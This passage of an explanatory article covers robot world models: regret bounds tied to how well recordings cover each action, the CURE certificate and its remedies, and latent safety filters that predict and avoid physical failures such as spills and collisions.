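‖α‖ = √(p × (1/p)²) = 1/√p

One over the square root of an action's share of the clips is 2 for an action in a quarter of them, 10 for an action in one in a hundred, and unbounded for an action that nobody took. When the best action and the planner's choice have shares p and q, the distance between them is √(1/p + 1/q), which depends mostly on the rarer action.

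For a model with an ε of 0.02, on a scale where regret can't exceed 1, the bound limits regret to about 0.2 if the rarer action appears in one clip in 100. If it appears in one clip in 10,000, the limit is 2, which rules out no possible level of regret.

The bound describes the worst case. A model that has learned how pushing works may well predict the result of a push that nobody filmed, but we can't verify that prediction from the recordings.

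### A test for when to trust the model

Nobody can calculate the bound directly, because it depends on the best action, which is unknown. Kim and colleagues therefore compare the planner with each fixed action b in turn:

certificate = predicted gain over b − estimated ε × ‖α_b − α‖

ε is estimated on clips held back from training. The model passes if the certificate is above a small negative tolerance for every b. Passing means that no single fixed action is likely to beat the planner by more than the tolerance. A similar calculation applies to a single decision.

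Their method, CURE (Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore), also uses the certificate to choose a remedy.

1. **Reweighting** suits actions that are rare in the data but not missing. The model trains again with more weight on them. Kim, Zhu and colleagues (2026) introduced the technique in *Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions*. Its guarantee requires overlap, which means that the data contain the actions of interest often enough to keep the weights under control.
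2. **More rollouts** means generating more imagined videos for each action, or scoring more actions. This helps when the data cover the leading candidates but their scores are too close to separate. It averages out noise but leaves systematic errors as they were.
3. **New data** is for actions that are nearly or entirely absent. CURE calculates how many clips each action lacks and has the robot carry it out. With 10,000 clips, 20 possible actions and a cap of 10 on the weights, each action needs 50 clips, so one with 10 clips lacks 40.

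The researchers tested CURE on several tasks, including one in which a simulated robot pushes blocks across a table. They scaled regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random one scores 1 on average.

| Decisions trusted in simulated table-top pushing | Average regret if trusted | Average regret of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Those that pass the certificate (22%) | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| The same share, chosen by pixel accuracy (PSNR) | 0.49 | 0.26 |

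Video quality was a misleading basis for choosing here, since the decisions with the most accurate pixels had the higher regret. Within any one trained model, pixel accuracy had almost no relation to regret. In one example from another task, a sharp video showed a robot arm's tip reaching its target, but the real arm missed. A model that CURE had corrected produced a blurred arm but led to the best available action.

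Which remedy worked depended on how many clips departed from a default action. When only 0.5 per cent did, neither reweighting nor scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 made a difference. Adding 300 clips of the missing actions cut regret from 0.73 to 0.29, while adding 300 clips of the usual behaviour cut it only to 0.38. When 5 per cent of the clips departed from the default, reweighting and then concentrating on the actions the planner favours cut regret from 0.25 to 0.14 without new data.

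These results are a good reason to judge a model by its coverage rather than by how its predictions look. But most decisions in the pushing task failed the certificate, so a robot would need a fallback for those cases.

CURE also needs to know which action each clip shows, and it assumes that no hidden cause links the action to the outcome. Passive video doesn't label the actions or rule out a hidden cause. On the slip road, even if every action were recorded, the planner that always merges would qualify for the certificate. Merges make up half of the clips, so the weight is small. Held-out film from the same road would confirm the 95 per cent figure, so the estimated error is close to zero. Yet the planner would lose 4.5 points per attempt.

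### What an average leaves out

An average regret of 0.06 could mean that every decision is slightly worse than the best available, or that 6 in 100 are as bad as a random action.

A plan with zero regret can still cause serious harm. Suppose a fast way of carrying tea earns 1 point more per trip than a safe way, but scalds someone once in 10,000 trips, with a penalty of 5,000 points. The fast way scores half a point more per trip on average, so a perfect planner chooses it. A penalty above 10,000 points would reverse the choice, so whether the planner chooses the safe way depends on the penalty someone sets.

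The scald is also hard to find in the data. A held-out set of 1,000 fast trips has a 90 per cent chance of containing no scald, and a model that never predicts one would look accurate on such a set. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, we would need about 30,000 trips without a scald.

### Being pessimistic about the unfamiliar

A common safeguard is to lower the scores of actions that the data hardly cover. Kim and colleagues compared CURE with several such rules. One penalises rare actions, another scores an action by the worst of several imagined videos, and another uses the lower end of the estimates from ten separately trained models.

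When 5 per cent of the clips departed from the default, the ordinary planner's regret averaged 0.26 over four tasks. Regret was slightly higher for the rules that used one model (0.28 to 0.30), and lower for the rule with ten models (0.24) and for CURE (0.18). Some extra regret may be acceptable, because a pessimistic planner gives up good but unfamiliar actions to avoid bad ones. The averages don't show whether the pessimistic planners avoided the worst actions.

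Penalising rare actions requires counting them, so it needs action labels or a reliable substitute. It also doesn't help when a common action, such as merging, has a hidden cause.

A popular alternative to counting is to check whether models disagree. If several models trained from different starting points predict different outcomes for an action, at least some of them must be wrong, so a planner can avoid that action. But models trained on the same recordings can all make the same mistake. For example, ten models trained on the slip-road film would all predict that 95 per cent of cars yield.

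### Filters that step in before a failure

A safety filter leaves the planner alone until its next action would make a failure unavoidable, then takes over. Engineers used to build such filters from hand-written equations, mostly to avoid collisions. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built one from a world model. It rests on the equation

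V(state) = min{ ℓ(state), max over actions of V(next state) }

A classifier supplies ℓ, which is negative if the current picture shows a failure, such as spilled sweets. The world model supplies the next state. V is therefore negative if a failure has already happened or if every available action leads to one. In a simulated task, a robot knocked two blocks over. ℓ became negative at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

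In the real-world test, a robot arm handled an open bag of Skittles. The training data were 1,300 recordings with actions: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of safe lifts and 150 of lifts that spilled. The researchers then used a second program that had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. It spilled Skittles in 11 of 15 trials without the filter and in 4 with it. In 3 of those 4, it dropped only one Skittle.

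The filter also worked for Skittles bags in new colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&Ms, which have stiffer bags and contents of different weights. Nakamura and colleagues say that a filter can only protect against outcomes the world model can predict, so the training data must include some unsafe behaviour.

A filter can be too cautious if the training data leaves out ways to escape danger, and too permissive if the data leaves out the dangers themselves. When the researchers trained a model of a simulated car on data without any right turns, the filter classified a position as unrecoverable if only a right turn could save the car.

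Passive video could help train the classifier in this design, which needs pictures labelled as failures or not but no record of actions. The internet has plenty of pictures of spills. Nakamura and colleagues labelled theirs by hand but think that existing AI models could do the labelling. Predicting which movement leads to a spill still requires recordings with actions.

### When the filter's own model is wrong

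A world model can wrongly predict that a situation is safe when its training data included nothing like it. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) describe a model of a car trained without recordings of the car entering a forbidden zone. When the model simulated the car driving into the zone, the car jumped to a safe place in the next frame, so a safety filter built on this model would miss the danger.

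Their solution is to treat a prediction as a failure if an ensemble of models disagrees about it too much. They set the threshold using held-out recordings, so that familiar situations seldom trigger it. They tested this on a simulated arm that pulls the middle block out of a stack of three:

| | Success | Failure | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Filter based on known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% |
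| Filter that also avoids uncertain predictions | 72% | 20% | 8% |

Failures fell by half, but a robot that still topples the stack one time in five isn't safe. Seo and colleagues also warn that a model can be wrong about situations that count as familiar.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, showed that an ensemble of models can be "confidently wrong". They trained a filter on a simulated car, then added a slippery patch where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's models agreed with each other as closely inside the patch as outside it, and the car hit an obstacle.

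Their own filter compares each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. If recent predictions have been off by some distance, it considers every state within that distance of the next prediction and acts as if the worst one were true. On the slippery patch, the prediction errors jumped and the filter steered away in time. In another test, a real robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the model received pictures two-thirds of a second late, the new filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best competing method.

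This approach has an important advantage over the others because its warnings are based on what actually happens, not the training data. It could even reveal a hidden cause, for example when the other car fails to slow down as predicted. But the robot must be able to survive the first wrong prediction and still have time to react.

Cao and Bansal say the method gives no formal guarantee of safety, but they prove a limit on how often the predictions miss by more than the allowed distance. For a 170-step run with the settings of their simulated arm, the limit is 40 per cent of steps, and it holds with 95 per cent probability if the run resembles those used for calibration. The arm had to move a globe past a vase, which a single bad step can topple.

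### Learning about harm without causing it

All of these safeguards work better with data on dangerous actions, and the obvious way to get that data is to take those actions. CURE's exploration step has the robot carry out the actions that are rarest in the recordings, including ones with worse predicted outcomes than its plan. This is harmless in simulated block-pushing but could cause harm in a kitchen, where some actions are rare because people avoid them as dangerous.

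Simulation is the easiest way to collect examples of failure without causing real damage. Cao and Bansal's training data for the globe and vase included 3,000 simulated runs, of which 1,286 failed. But a model can learn correctly from a simulated failure only if the simulator reproduces that failure accurately. Nakamura and colleagues write that it would be extremely difficult to design a model of how the gripper, the soft bag and the sweets affect one another.

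A classifier can learn what a failure looks like from recorded accidents without causing further harm, but uploaded crash videos don't show how risky an action is.

Robots can also experiment where the harm is small and easy to undo, for example by spilling M&Ms 150 times instead of coffee. But what they learn may not carry over, even when the task changes only slightly. A filter that fails on a stiffer bag of M&Ms is unlikely to be reliable with a full cup of coffee.

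Making an experiment harmless can remove what a model needs to learn from it. The program that spilled so many Skittles had learned from recordings of people lifting the bag by its closed end. Nakamura and colleagues had sealed the bag for those recordings so that nothing could fall out. They did this deliberately to get a program that behaved badly, but an engineer who sealed the bag only to avoid a mess would have got the same result.

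Starting small and working up is safer when the harm grows gradually. For example, a robot can carry a cup a little faster each time and watch how the liquid moves. This approach works badly when the threshold is sudden. A robot that pushes a cup towards the edge of a table in 1 cm steps will observe the same harmless slide each time until the cup's centre passes the edge and the cup falls. Adolph's infants faced a nearly as sharp threshold at the gaps.

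Some risky actions can be reversed in their early stages. A car on a slip road can indicate and move towards the line, then check whether the other driver slows down before it merges. The driver's response replaces some of the information in the missing glance, and the car can still pull back. Some risk remains, because a driver who slows down may change their mind.

Other actions, such as touching a wire that may be live, may have no gentle version to try. Engineers can forbid these without data on the actions' effects, but a person must already know that the action is dangerous, and the robot must be able to recognise the situation reliably.
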